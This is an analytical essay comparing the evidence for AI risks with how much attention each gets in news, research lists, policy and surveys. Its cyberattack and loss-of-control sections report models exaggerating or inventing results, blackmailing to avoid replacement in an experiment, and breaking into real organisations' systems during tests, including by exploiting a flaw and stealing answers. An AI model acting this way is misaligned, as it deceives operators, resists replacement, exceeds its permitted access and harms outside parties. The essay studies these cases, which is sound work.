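In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their data, 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, cover some harms better than others. Both collections define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over years, such as a decline in critical thinking, rarely appear. Li and colleagues also suspect that sensational, easily understood cases like deepfakes are overrepresented, while companies have little reason to publicize faults they find during development.

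Differences in reporting rates can easily outweigh differences in harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software wrongly rejects 100,000 job applicants and each rejection has a 1 in 50,000 chance of reaching the news. A database will end up with about two cases. If pranksters make 50 fake videos of politicians and reporters cover 60% of them, it will end up with 30. The videos get 15 times as many entries, even though the software has 2,000 times as many victims as there are videos. Anyone who compares shares of incidents with shares of attention has to allow for these differences in reporting.

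The results also depend on how researchers classify incidents. Li and colleagues found that malicious use contributed to 198 of their 499 generative AI incidents, more than any other cause, and that most victims had never used the AI system involved. An earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues covered 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI and found the reverse on both points. Li and colleagues think the results differ because generative AI causes different harms. That is plausible, but the two teams also classified cases differently. When a report left the outcome unclear, Li and colleagues assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, they coded the case as though the decision had been wrong.

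Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, treats media reports as an early warning rather than a full measure of harm. That seems right, because a database is good evidence that a harm occurs but doesn't reliably show how common it is.

### Fraud and deepfakes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the broadest recent review of the evidence. More than 100 experts helped prepare it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and it covers research published before December 2025. It concludes that the harms from fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

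Fraud is among the better-counted crimes. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 859,532 complaints for 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, up from $12.5 billion a year earlier. Those totals don't separate AI-assisted crime from other crime. The number of complaints fell slightly from 880,418, which isn't what one would expect if AI had greatly increased the number of scams, though it is compatible with fewer, more lucrative ones. Adding an "AI" box to the complaint form would help only a little, since victims don't recognize the most convincing fakes.

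Experiments fill part of this gap. Heiding and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a link, to 101 volunteers. Ordinary spam got 12% of its recipients to click. Emails that AI researched and wrote without help got 54%, the same as emails by human experts. With only about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on that 54% is around 20 percentage points either way, so the tie may be a coincidence. The difference between AI emails and ordinary spam is too large to attribute to chance. In a 2025 test that Heiding designed with Reuters, about 11% of 108 older volunteers clicked. The emails and volunteers differed, so the two figures aren't comparable, but they are a reason not to quote 54% as a general success rate.

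The evidence for fraud overall is at the highest level, but the evidence for AI's share of it is weaker. That evidence includes many recorded incidents, some involving companies that lost money to deepfakes of their own executives, and experiments that give good reason to think AI makes fraud cheaper to commit.

### Discrimination

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and has no chapter on bias, which the 2025 edition covered. Bias is one of the harms with the most direct measurements, and a reader who treated the report as a complete list of risks would miss it.

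The clearest measurement of harm comes from Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), who examined software that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs and treated them as a measure of need. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, it underestimated how sick Black patients were. At the hospital studied, correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The study measured harm across a population of patients, but only at one hospital.

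Nobody has done the same for hiring, where the best evidence is experimental. Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with advice from a simulated AI that favoured one race. When the bias was severe, people followed the AI's advice up to 90% of the time. This matters because companies often answer complaints about bias by promising that a human makes the final decision.

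Other results suggest smaller effects, and not always in the expected direction. An and colleagues (2025) had several leading models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. The models rated women slightly higher than equally qualified men, but rated Black men lower. The researchers estimated that these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. The software company Workday said in an age discrimination lawsuit that its tools had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications. Even a one-point bias in a tool used that widely would affect many people, but only the companies have the records needed to measure it.

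### Job loss

Economists studying AI's effect on jobs have an advantage because governments and payroll firms already count jobs. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A year earlier, they had estimated a similar gap at 13%. They did not find that AI had displaced workers in general. Using earlier data, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found no effect on total employment, but some signs of weaker demand for beginners in occupations such as writing.

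The Banque de France (October 2026) found a similar pattern in France. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in other occupations, with no discernible fall in the total number of employees. By contrast, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in November 2026. Young Canadians were also finding fewer openings in jobs with little exposure to AI.

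That last detail suggests another cause. If hiring of young people fell by 12% in exposed jobs and by 9% in unexposed ones, AI could at most account for the difference of three points, and whatever hurt both groups would account for the rest. Even the three points might come from something else. Software, for example, is one of the occupations most exposed to AI, but software companies also hired heavily in 2021 and then faced higher interest rates.

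Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) got around some of these problems by linking a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. They compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who had not, and ruled out average effects larger than about 2%. But their data end in 2024, and an average over existing workers could miss young people who were never hired. The figures on job loss are therefore evidence of the strongest kind, but nobody can yet say with confidence how much of the change they show is due to AI.

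### Election misinformation

Two very large experiments appeared in December 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the techniques that increased persuasion most also tended to make the models less accurate. Lin and colleagues ran similar conversations before elections. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points.

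These effects are much larger than political advertising usually achieves. But the researchers had recruited people to talk politics with a chatbot. A campaign would have to persuade voters to do that for free, and the voters least interested in politics are the most likely to decline.

Evidence from actual campaigns is weaker. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) reviewed 78 uses of AI in elections around the world, collected by the magazine *WIRED*. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them, including some where candidates had used AI to translate their speeches. They argued that cheap editing or an actor would have worked just as well in most of the deceptive cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes real-world manipulation with AI as documented but not yet widespread.

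The evidence on election misinformation therefore includes both incidents and unusually good experiments. It doesn't include any measured harm, and it might never, because to show that AI had changed a result, we would have to know how people would have voted without it.

### Cyberattack

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to try to hack about thirty organizations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that the group broke into a small number of them. Claude also exaggerated its successes and sometimes invented them, so it was less useful to the group than one would expect from its share of the work.

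Three months later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* confirmed that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI, and cited a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report described AI as most helpful in preparing attacks and said that no AI system was yet carrying out an attack entirely by itself.

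That judgment lasted until July, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had broken into the live systems of Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. No person had chosen the target. OpenAI concluded that abilities which had looked theoretical in tests also work against real companies.

It is less clear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves the question open. Hugging Face's security staff detected the intrusion and used their own AI models to reconstruct what had happened. Counting attacks couldn't settle the question unless the count also included attacks that AI had helped to prevent. The evidence for cyberattack clearly reaches the incident step but goes no higher, because there is nothing comparable to a household survey.

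### Biological weapons

Researchers have tested AI's knowledge of biology far more thoroughly than its usefulness to a would-be attacker. Götting and colleagues (2025) wrote 322 difficult questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered 22.1% of the questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. During 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. According to a briefing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by the think tank BISI, 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse.

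The evidence so far concerns what models know, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether that knowledge helps. The researchers randomly assigned 153 beginners to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models for a series of laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

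This is the strongest result against the scenario, and a much better guide to real danger than an exam. But so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could detect only a very large difference. The AI group also did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. The trial used models from mid-2025. A repeat with today's models could come out differently, and until someone runs one, the trial becomes less reassuring with each new release.

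By contrast, expert forecasts suggest that more capable AI would raise the risk of an epidemic. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and said it would rise to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the test by Götting and colleagues. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but it had already done so when they answered.

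The experiments have conflicting results, and the rest of the evidence is forecasts, which are weaker. The trial tested the link that worries people most, whether advice from AI makes people more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is difficult to assess how much material obstacles, such as getting supplies, still hold attackers back.

### Loss of control

For years the evidence for loss of control came from argument, forecasts and laboratory experiments. In one of the best-known experiments, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic placed 16 models from several companies in a fictional firm, where the models could read email and learned that someone planned to replace them. In one version, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to achieve its goal, and they knew of no such behaviour in real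 use. As late as February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control.

The July disclosures added a new kind of evidence. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models got into the real systems of three outside organizations in six of 141,006 test runs. Companies have an interest in how such stories sound, and Marcus would say that frightening ones impress investors. But Hugging Face had reported the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI explained where it came from, so the evidence for the central event doesn't come from one company alone.

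The two cases differ more than the headlines suggested. Mitchell's point that engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet fits Anthropic's tests well. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with a contractor it did, and Claude mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise. OpenAI's models had no direct access and got out through a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI describes them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, to the point of stealing the answers.

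Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and it found no model pursuing a goal of its own. But Anthropic is judging itself, and some details fit its conclusion better than others. The oldest of the three models recognized in all four of its runs that its target was real but continued, while the newest stopped when it realized this. That would be encouraging if it were a trend, but Anthropic admits that three uncontrolled cases can't establish one.

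The incidents are direct evidence for the first part of loss of control, AI acting against its operators' wishes. The second part is whether people can stop it, and Hugging Face's staff did stop the intrusion. In Anthropic's case, nobody tried to stop the AI because nobody knew what it was doing. The earliest incident dated from April, the company found it in July, and neither of the two victims it managed to reach had noticed anything. That failure to notice is worrying, but it's different from people trying and failing to regain control of a system. The case also shows a weakness in the databases. The monitor's entry, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), exists only because Anthropic checked its own records and published what it found. The entry also records one event where Anthropic counts three.

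The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, took a graver view. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that the OpenAI episode combined three conditions researchers had warned about, in a real system rather than a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The panel's first lesson is that people neglected basic security, but it worries more that current training can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions. In July, before OpenAI's disclosure, Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026) reported the panel's warning that there is no scientific guarantee against agents violating instructions.

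The panel does not predict severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. Bengio co-chairs the panel and also led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the two reviews are not fully independent.

In October, the testing organization METR provided a more independent check by reviewing the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. The report also covers automated research and chemical and biological weapons, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains. Anthropic had judged that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out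 misalignment".

METR's view is the strongest evidence against an imminent catastrophe, but it will become outdated as models become more capable. Since the events of 2026, the evidence for the first half of the scenario has included recorded incidents as well as experiments. The second half, in which people try to stop an AI system and can't, still depends on experiments, forecasts and argument.

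### Human extinction

It's tempting to let extinction ride up the scale with loss of control, since the most-discussed stories of extinction begin with an AI that escapes. But the chance of extinction by that route is a product:

chance of extinction = chance of permanent loss of control × chance that it leads to extinction

Someone who puts the first chance at 20% and the second at 10% gets a 2% chance of extinction. If the summer's incidents persuade her to raise the first to 30%, her estimate should rise to 3%. The incidents therefore have some bearing on extinction, but none of them tested the second chance, which is still 10%. One could argue for raising it too, because skilled hacking is a small sign of the power an AI would need to do worse. But any increase should be small, because killing eight billion people is so much harder than breaking into a company.

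In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer and colleagues at the research organization RAND tried to examine that distance directly by considering nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate damage to the climate. They could not describe a scenario in which AI would conclusively be able to kill everyone, because people are numerous, spread out and adaptable, but they couldn't rule extinction out either. They thought an AI would need to want extinction, gain control of important physical systems, get human help or avoid detection for long enough, and then keep itself running with nobody left to maintain it. The 2026 incidents are weak evidence about, at most, the second and third of these requirements.

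Forecasts are stronger evidence than argument when the forecasters have a record on similar questions. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Nobody has a record on questions like this one, so these forecasts add little to the arguments behind them.

The table gives the highest step that each scenario has reached.

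| Scenario | Highest step reached | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deepfakes | Counted harm for fraud as a whole; recorded incidents for AI's part in it | How much of the loss AI causes |
| Discrimination | Counted harm, but only within single systems | Outside access to companies' records |
| Job loss | Population counts, with the cause in dispute | Separating AI from other reasons for weak hiring |
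| Election misinformation | Recorded incidents, backed by large experiments | Any measured effect on a result |
| Cyberattack | Recorded incidents | Total damage, and whether attackers or defenders gain more |
| Biological weapons | Controlled experiments, with conflicting results | Whether current models help beginners in a real laboratory |
| Loss of control | Recorded incidents of agents exceeding their limits; experiments for the rest | Any known case of people trying and failing to regain control |
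| Human extinction | Expert forecasts, by forecasters with no record on such questions | Evidence for the steps between loss of control and extinction |

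## Which AI risks get the most attention?

We can compare the ranking by evidence with several rankings by attention. Researchers have counted the risks mentioned in news articles, academic lists of AI dangers, bills and government reports, and they have asked AI researchers and the public what worries them. Existential risk doesn't come first in any of these counts, but its position varies widely.

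### The news

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) made the broadest count of AI risks in the news. They used GDELT, a database that monitors online news, to find English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained any of 41 AI keywords. The search returned more than 1.2 million links. They kept only links to national news outlets with a known political leaning. Paywalls and dead links prevented about three-quarters of the downloads, which left 42,853 articles.

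GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then picked out the articles that described an effect of AI, summarized each harmful effect in a sentence and assigned each summary to a category. This yielded 47,731 harmful effects from 16,312 articles in 27 countries. An article could count towards several categories.

| Type of risk | Share of articles | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job loss and other economic harm (25.3%), deception and manipulation (18.5%) |
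| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy (13.6%), discrimination (13.0%), copyright |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Overreliance on AI, harm to mental health, loss of creativity |
| Content safety | 8.29% | Sexual deepfakes, child abuse images, hate speech |
| Existential | 7.24% | Extinction, loss of control, AI that works against human interests |
| Environmental | 1.86% | Use of electricity and water, damage from mining |

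On these figures, newspapers wrote about jobs more than three times as often as about existential risk, even though the existential category covers loss of control as well as extinction. The 7.24% is a share of only the articles that reported some harm, and most articles about AI reported none. Of all 42,853 articles, about 1,180 mentioned existential risk, which is less than 3%.

To check GPT-4o's sorting, two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand. GPT-4o's overall agreement with them was weak, at 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it reached 0.84 for existential risk. It found 95% of the summaries that the researchers had called existential, but a quarter of those it labelled existential belonged in other categories. Correcting for both errors would lower the 7.24% figure to about 5.7%, though this estimate is rough because the test included only 38 existential summaries.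 The instructions printed in the paper define existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently because of a copying mistake, so GPT-4o must have relied mainly on the category's name.

A bigger problem is that the table leaves out six of the twelve categories, which Allaham and colleagues dropped because GPT-4o missed too many cases in them. One was system and operational risks, such as security flaws and malfunctions, which made up 14% of all the harmful effects and would have come third. With all twelve included, existential risk comes ninth, with 3.5% of the effects, just behind complaints that AI is hard to use. Concentration of power comes last with 1%, but that figure is almost certainly too low because GPT-4o found barely a quarter of the cases that people had identified.

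Existential risk got somewhat more coverage in Europe and the Middle East (9.0% of articles in each) than in North America (6.7%), and more in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%). The highest figure, 23.1%, came from right-leaning outlets in Australia and New Zealand, but these supplied very few articles.

The same three researchers sorted the news differently in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, using 12,385 articles from six countries and the seven risk categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large collection of published lists of AI risks. GPT-4o scored 0.90 in a check on 300 summaries. The study isn't independent confirmation, because it used the same news database and period as before and so examined much of the same coverage.

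Economic, social and environmental harms were the most common risk category in the United States (37% of articles) and South Africa. Malicious use of AI was the most common in Britain (38%), India, Australia and Israel. "AI system safety, failures and limitations" ranged from 14% of articles in Australia to 21% in Israel.

That last category includes existential risk, but it also covers chatbots that give unreliable answers and models whose decisions nobody can explain. It therefore doesn't show that the first study missed most of the coverage of existential risk. In this category, left-leaning American outlets complained about ChatGPT's crude safeguards, while right-leaning ones wrote about AI wiping out humanity.

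The figures for discrimination can be misread in the same way. Discrimination appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning American outlets and 24.9% of those from left-leaning ones. Many of the right-leaning articles objected to AI they considered biased against conservatives, for example because Google's Gemini had drawn America's founders as people of color. The 36.1% is therefore a poor measure of concern about biased hiring software.

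### Is the news as gloomy as critics say?

In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen thinks the research as a whole shows that news coverage of AI tends to be positive rather than preoccupied with doom. In a 2018 study of British news, nearly 60% of articles about AI centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. A later review of 30 studies found largely positive coverage with an economic slant. Some observers, however, think journalists are obsessed with doom. Nielsen cites Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who has documented what she calls an "AI panic". She argues that some journalists put claims about extinction first and so divert attention from discrimination and environmental damage. Nielsen accepts that such articles exist.

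Most of that research predates ChatGPT. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) examined three leading American daily newspapers and found that their coverage was cautious and emphasized everyday uses and current effects more than speculative futures. Articles were more positive when only the people who made or sold an AI tool discussed it.

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) asked whether the caution in articles about AI has anything to do with AI. They had two language models state the moral of each of 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East, and of 4,000 articles on other subjects. North American articles about AI were far more likely to have cautionary morals about greed, exploitation and bias. About 33% of them were negative in tone, compared with 13% to 15% elsewhere.

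North American articles on other subjects were even more negative than those about AI, at about 41%. Once Piper and Pearman allowed for tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions fell from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. So the alarming tone of American news about AI mostly reflects how American newspapers write about everything. The most negative North American articles about AI concerned politics, which suggests that extinction isn't what makes the coverage negative, although Piper and Pearman didn't count types of risk.

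### What has changed since 2024?

All these counts by type of risk end in October 2024, and nobody seems to have published a comparable one for 2025 or 2026. Even Piper and Pearman's study, published in October 2026, used no articles from after September 2024. This gap is serious because the counts exclude the Hugging Face intrusion and Coxon's resignation.

Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, searched more than 1,600 English-language outlets for January 2025 to June 2026. The figures are partial, but about 10% of all stories mentioned AI, about 2% mentioned climate change and only about 0.05% mentioned both, so roughly one AI story in 200 also mentioned climate change. That agrees with the tiny environmental share in the earlier count. However, the search would have missed stories about a data center's water supply or its effect on electricity bills unless they also used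 the words "climate change". Those local complaints drove much of the American opposition to data centers in 2026.

The OECD, whose monitor collects news reports of AI incidents, says that incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (OECD, 2026) sorts these reports into 14 themes and finds that some, such as synthetic media and cyberattacks, become more or less prominent over time. Because the monitor covers incidents and near-term hazards, it is a poor measure of how much attention extinction risk gets.

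An average over a long period can also hide a brief surge in coverage. Suppose that newspapers published the same number of articles in each of the 34 months that Allaham and colleagues studied, and that existential risk appeared in 40% of articles in one month and 6% in every other month. The average would be only about 7%, and people who remembered the month of heavy coverage would find that figure hard to believe.

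### Academic lists of risks

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects documents that try to classify the risks of AI, including academic papers and reports by governments and companies. It quotes every risk described in them and sorts these entries into seven domains and 24 subdomains. By March 2025 it had 1,612 entries from 65 documents. These documents are the "research papers" that *Regulating AI* compared with the reports of US state committees.

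The table gives two measures of attention in the collection: how many documents mention a risk at all, and what share of the entries concern it. It also gives the news figures for the same seven domains. The news column pools all six countries, and nearly two-thirds of its articles are American.

| Domain | News articles | Research documents | Research entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36% | 76% | 19% |
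| Malicious actors and misuse | 33% | 71% | 16% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20% | 70% | 15% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 19% | 75% | 26% |
| Misinformation | 19% | 46% | 4% |
| Privacy and security | 15% | 68% | 12% |
| Human-computer interaction | 9% | 49% | 7% |

The percentages for documents are much higher than those for news because a document that lists AI risks will cover many of them, while a news story usually covers one or two. The order within each column is therefore a better guide to how much attention each risk gets. AI system safety ranks fourth in the news, a close second among research documents and first among entries. Misinformation has nearly the same percentage as AI system safety in the news but ranks last in both research columns.

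The difference between documents and entries is more striking in the subdomains. AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones, the subdomain closest to loss of control, appears in 48% of the documents but accounts for only 7% of the entries. The same data could therefore be used to argue that researchers are preoccupied with rogue AI or that they hardly discuss it. The share of documents depends on how many authors thought the risk worth listing, while the share of entries also depends on how finely they divided it.

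Toxic content ranks second among the 24 subdomains by entries, with 8% of the total, but only joint fourteenth by documents, appearing in 33% of them. Authors who cover it tend to list risks such as hate speech, violence and pornography separately. The difference is most extreme for multi-agent risks, which arise when many AI systems interact. Only three documents mention them, but those documents list roughly 16 each, which together make up about 3% of all entries. Counting documents is the safer way to measure attention because one author who lists many risks can't change the result much, though it gives a passing mention as much weight as a whole chapter.

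By that method, AI that pursues its own goals comes sixth, appearing in 48% of documents. Discrimination comes first (63%), followed by loss of privacy (59%), cyberattacks and weapons (57%), unreliable performance (56%), and disinformation and surveillance (51%). The average document covers eight of the 24 subdomains, or a third, so 48% is well above average.

In December 2025, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced nine more frameworks and about 200 more entries for the repository. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* now gives a total of more than 1,700 entries from 74 frameworks. Neither page gives new percentages. AI that pursues its own goals was mentioned in 31 of the earlier 65 documents, or 48%. The share is now between 42% (31 of 74), if none of the nine additions mentions this risk, and 54% (40 of 74), if all nine do. At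 least two of the nine cover loss of control, so the minimum is unlikely.

These figures describe lists of AI risks, but most research isn't a list. The repository would not include a study that measures how often face recognition software misidentifies people, so publishing more of these studies would not change the figures. The repository is therefore good evidence of which risks specialists think belong in an overview, but weak evidence of what they work on.

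### Bills, laws and government reports

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has also mapped which risks appear in policy documents. It had a language model rate about 1,000 documents from AGORA, a collection of AI laws, bills and policies, against the same 24 subdomains.

The five subdomains covered in the most documents are security vulnerabilities in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The five covered in the fewest are AI welfare (the interests AI systems might have if they turned out to be sentient), multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human work and culture, concentration of power and environmental harm. AI that pursues its own goals falls somewhere among the 14 in between.

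AI welfare and multi-agent risks are rare in the research documents too, appearing in 3% and 5% of them. The other three neglected subjects are much more common there, with concentration of power in 41% of the documents, environmental harm in 38% and the devaluation of human work in 35%. The initiative suggests that legislators may find it easier to write about risks that match existing legal concepts. This makes sense, because a legislator who worries about leaked medical records can extend a privacy law, but one who worries that AI devalues human creativity has less existing law to build on.

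The initiative points out weaknesses in its own map. Most of the documents are proposals from the US federal government, so a bill that died in committee may count as much as a law in force. The language model also tended to count documents as covering a risk whenever they used the vocabulary of governance. This probably inflates the ranking of governance failure, which came second, because almost any bill about AI contains such vocabulary.

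*Regulating AI* is a useful check because its researchers themselves read all 18 reports that US state AI committees had published and counted every risk mentioned, however briefly. Familiar risks appeared in the committtee reports and the research documents at similar rates. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 61% of the committee reports and 70% of the research documents, and overreliance on AI appeared in 27% and 32%, respectively.

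The committees mentioned the more dramatic risks much less often than the research documents did. None of them mentioned AI that pursues its own goals, and only 13% mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57% of the research documents. The comparison is a little unfair, because Slattery and colleagues chose documents that listed risks, while eleven of the committees had economic growth among their aims. The committees wrote about AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, and in agriculture they mentioned no risks. They also wrote before the events of summer 2026, and a committee that met today might well discuss an AI system that broke into another company.

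### What worries AI researchers

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers to take a survey in the summer of 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into 51 categories.

Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control, the difficulty of making AI do what people want, had 4.0%. Existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4%, behind the public's poor understanding of AI (5.4%) and hype (5.1%).

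O'Donovan and colleagues emphasize how few researchers chose existential risk "despite the prominence given to these risks in media and policy", but they don't measure that prominence. The contrast looks much weaker in the available counts. Existential risk appeared in about 7% of news articles that reported a harm from AI, and it was the main worry of about 3% of researchers. These percentages aren't directly comparable, since an article can mention several risks, but neither shows that the press is preoccupied with a fear that scientists don't share.

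The 3.4% also depends on how the team divided the answers. It had separate categories for existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together these come to at most 10.4%, almost as much as malicious use. But O'Donovan and colleagues note that malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use together appeared in nearly a quarter of answers. On any sensible grouping, researchers in 2024 worried more about what people would do with AI than about what AI would do by itself.

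This may seem to conflict with the survey that Alexander cited, in which over half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something comparable. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for such probabilities treats them as if they had special access to the future and hides how uncertain they are.

But the two results can both be true. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 10% and be almost certain that fake videos will damage elections. She would be in the worried majority if asked for a probability, but she might well answer "misinformation" if asked for her greatest worry. The open-ended question is the better measure of attention because it shows what people bring up without prompting. It doesn't measure how likely they think each risk is.

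Among researchers who thought that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most mental tasks) was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. In the same group, 2% named hype, compared with 10% of the other researchers. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias.

Only about 5% of those invited completed the survey, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. More than three-quarters of respondents worked at universities or research organizations, so the results are a weaker guide to opinion inside AI companies. The results also predate the incidents of 2026 by two years.

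### What worries the public

O'Donovan and colleagues compared the researchers' answers with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. When both groups chose from a list of ways AI might harm people's lives, they picked the same top three: disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was fewer social interactions.

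The groups disagreed far more about whether AI was worth having. Twenty-eight percent of the public thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 9% of researchers. More than a third of the public didn't believe AI could have a positive effect on their lives, while under 1% of researchers said the same about people in general.

The agreement on harms shouldn't carry much weight, because the researchers came from 92 countries and the public from one, and people who choose from a list can't add harms that aren't on it. A survey from 2023 also can't show how people felt after Coxon's post. A new poll would need an open question like the one O'Donovan and colleagues asked, because a question that mentions extinction will make some people think of it for the first time.

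### Specialist forums

Existential risk is most likely to dominate discussion on websites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people who worry about advanced AI publish much of their work. But no one seems to have counted the topics on these sites using categories comparable to those used for news or research.

The Alignment Forum exists to discuss how to keep advanced AI under human control, so we would expect loss of control to be a leading subject there. A large share of posts on the subject would reflect why people joined the forum, but would be little evidence of how the wider public divides its attention. The 81 papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed have the same limitation, because the review's search terms guaranteed that nearly all of them would concern existential risk.

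Searching the forums for keywords would be quick but unreliable. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), a study of financial news, describes an article that contained both "threat" and "artificial intelligence", but the threat was the government's treatment of universities, and AI came up only in a remark about its beneficial use. When the researchers read 20 articles from each of their 18 topics, 11 of the 20 on cybersecurity concerned a risk from AI, and none of the 20 on stock analysts' forecasts did. Two people could instead read 500 randomly chosen forum posts and sort them into the 24 MIT subdomains, which would take them a few weeks.

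On the evidence so far, critics who say that extinction dominates the debate are probably right about some forums and about the week of Coxon's post. They are wrong about the news between 2022 and 2024, when readers were far more likely to see a story about jobs than one about extinction. They are also wrong about the state committees, which ignored extinction altogether.

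## Do the risks with the least evidence get the most attention?

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) came close to testing the critics' descriptive claim directly in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. They compared the risks that AI developers and researchers write about with the harms reported in the news. Researchers gave broad social harms, such as inequality, the most extra attention relative to news reports. This is some evidence against the critics' claim, but incident counts are a poor measure of evidence, and one narrow category does fit it.

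### Developers, researchers and incidents

Developers who share a model on Hugging Face can publish a *model card*, a short document that describes what the model does and where it may fail. Rao and colleagues collected 461,181 of these cards in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and developers had left the template's request for details unanswered in 52,983 of those. GPT-4o extracted 37,401 mentions of a risk from the 9,668 cards with real content. Many mentions were copies, which Rao and colleagues kept in their comparison because the same risk can also recur across research papers and news reports. The result therefore partly measures how often developers paste in somebody else's text.

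The data on researchers' views came from an early version of the MIT repository, which had 967 risks from 43 published lists. Data on harms came from the AI Incident Database, which by January 2025 held 869 incidents based on 4,406 media reports.

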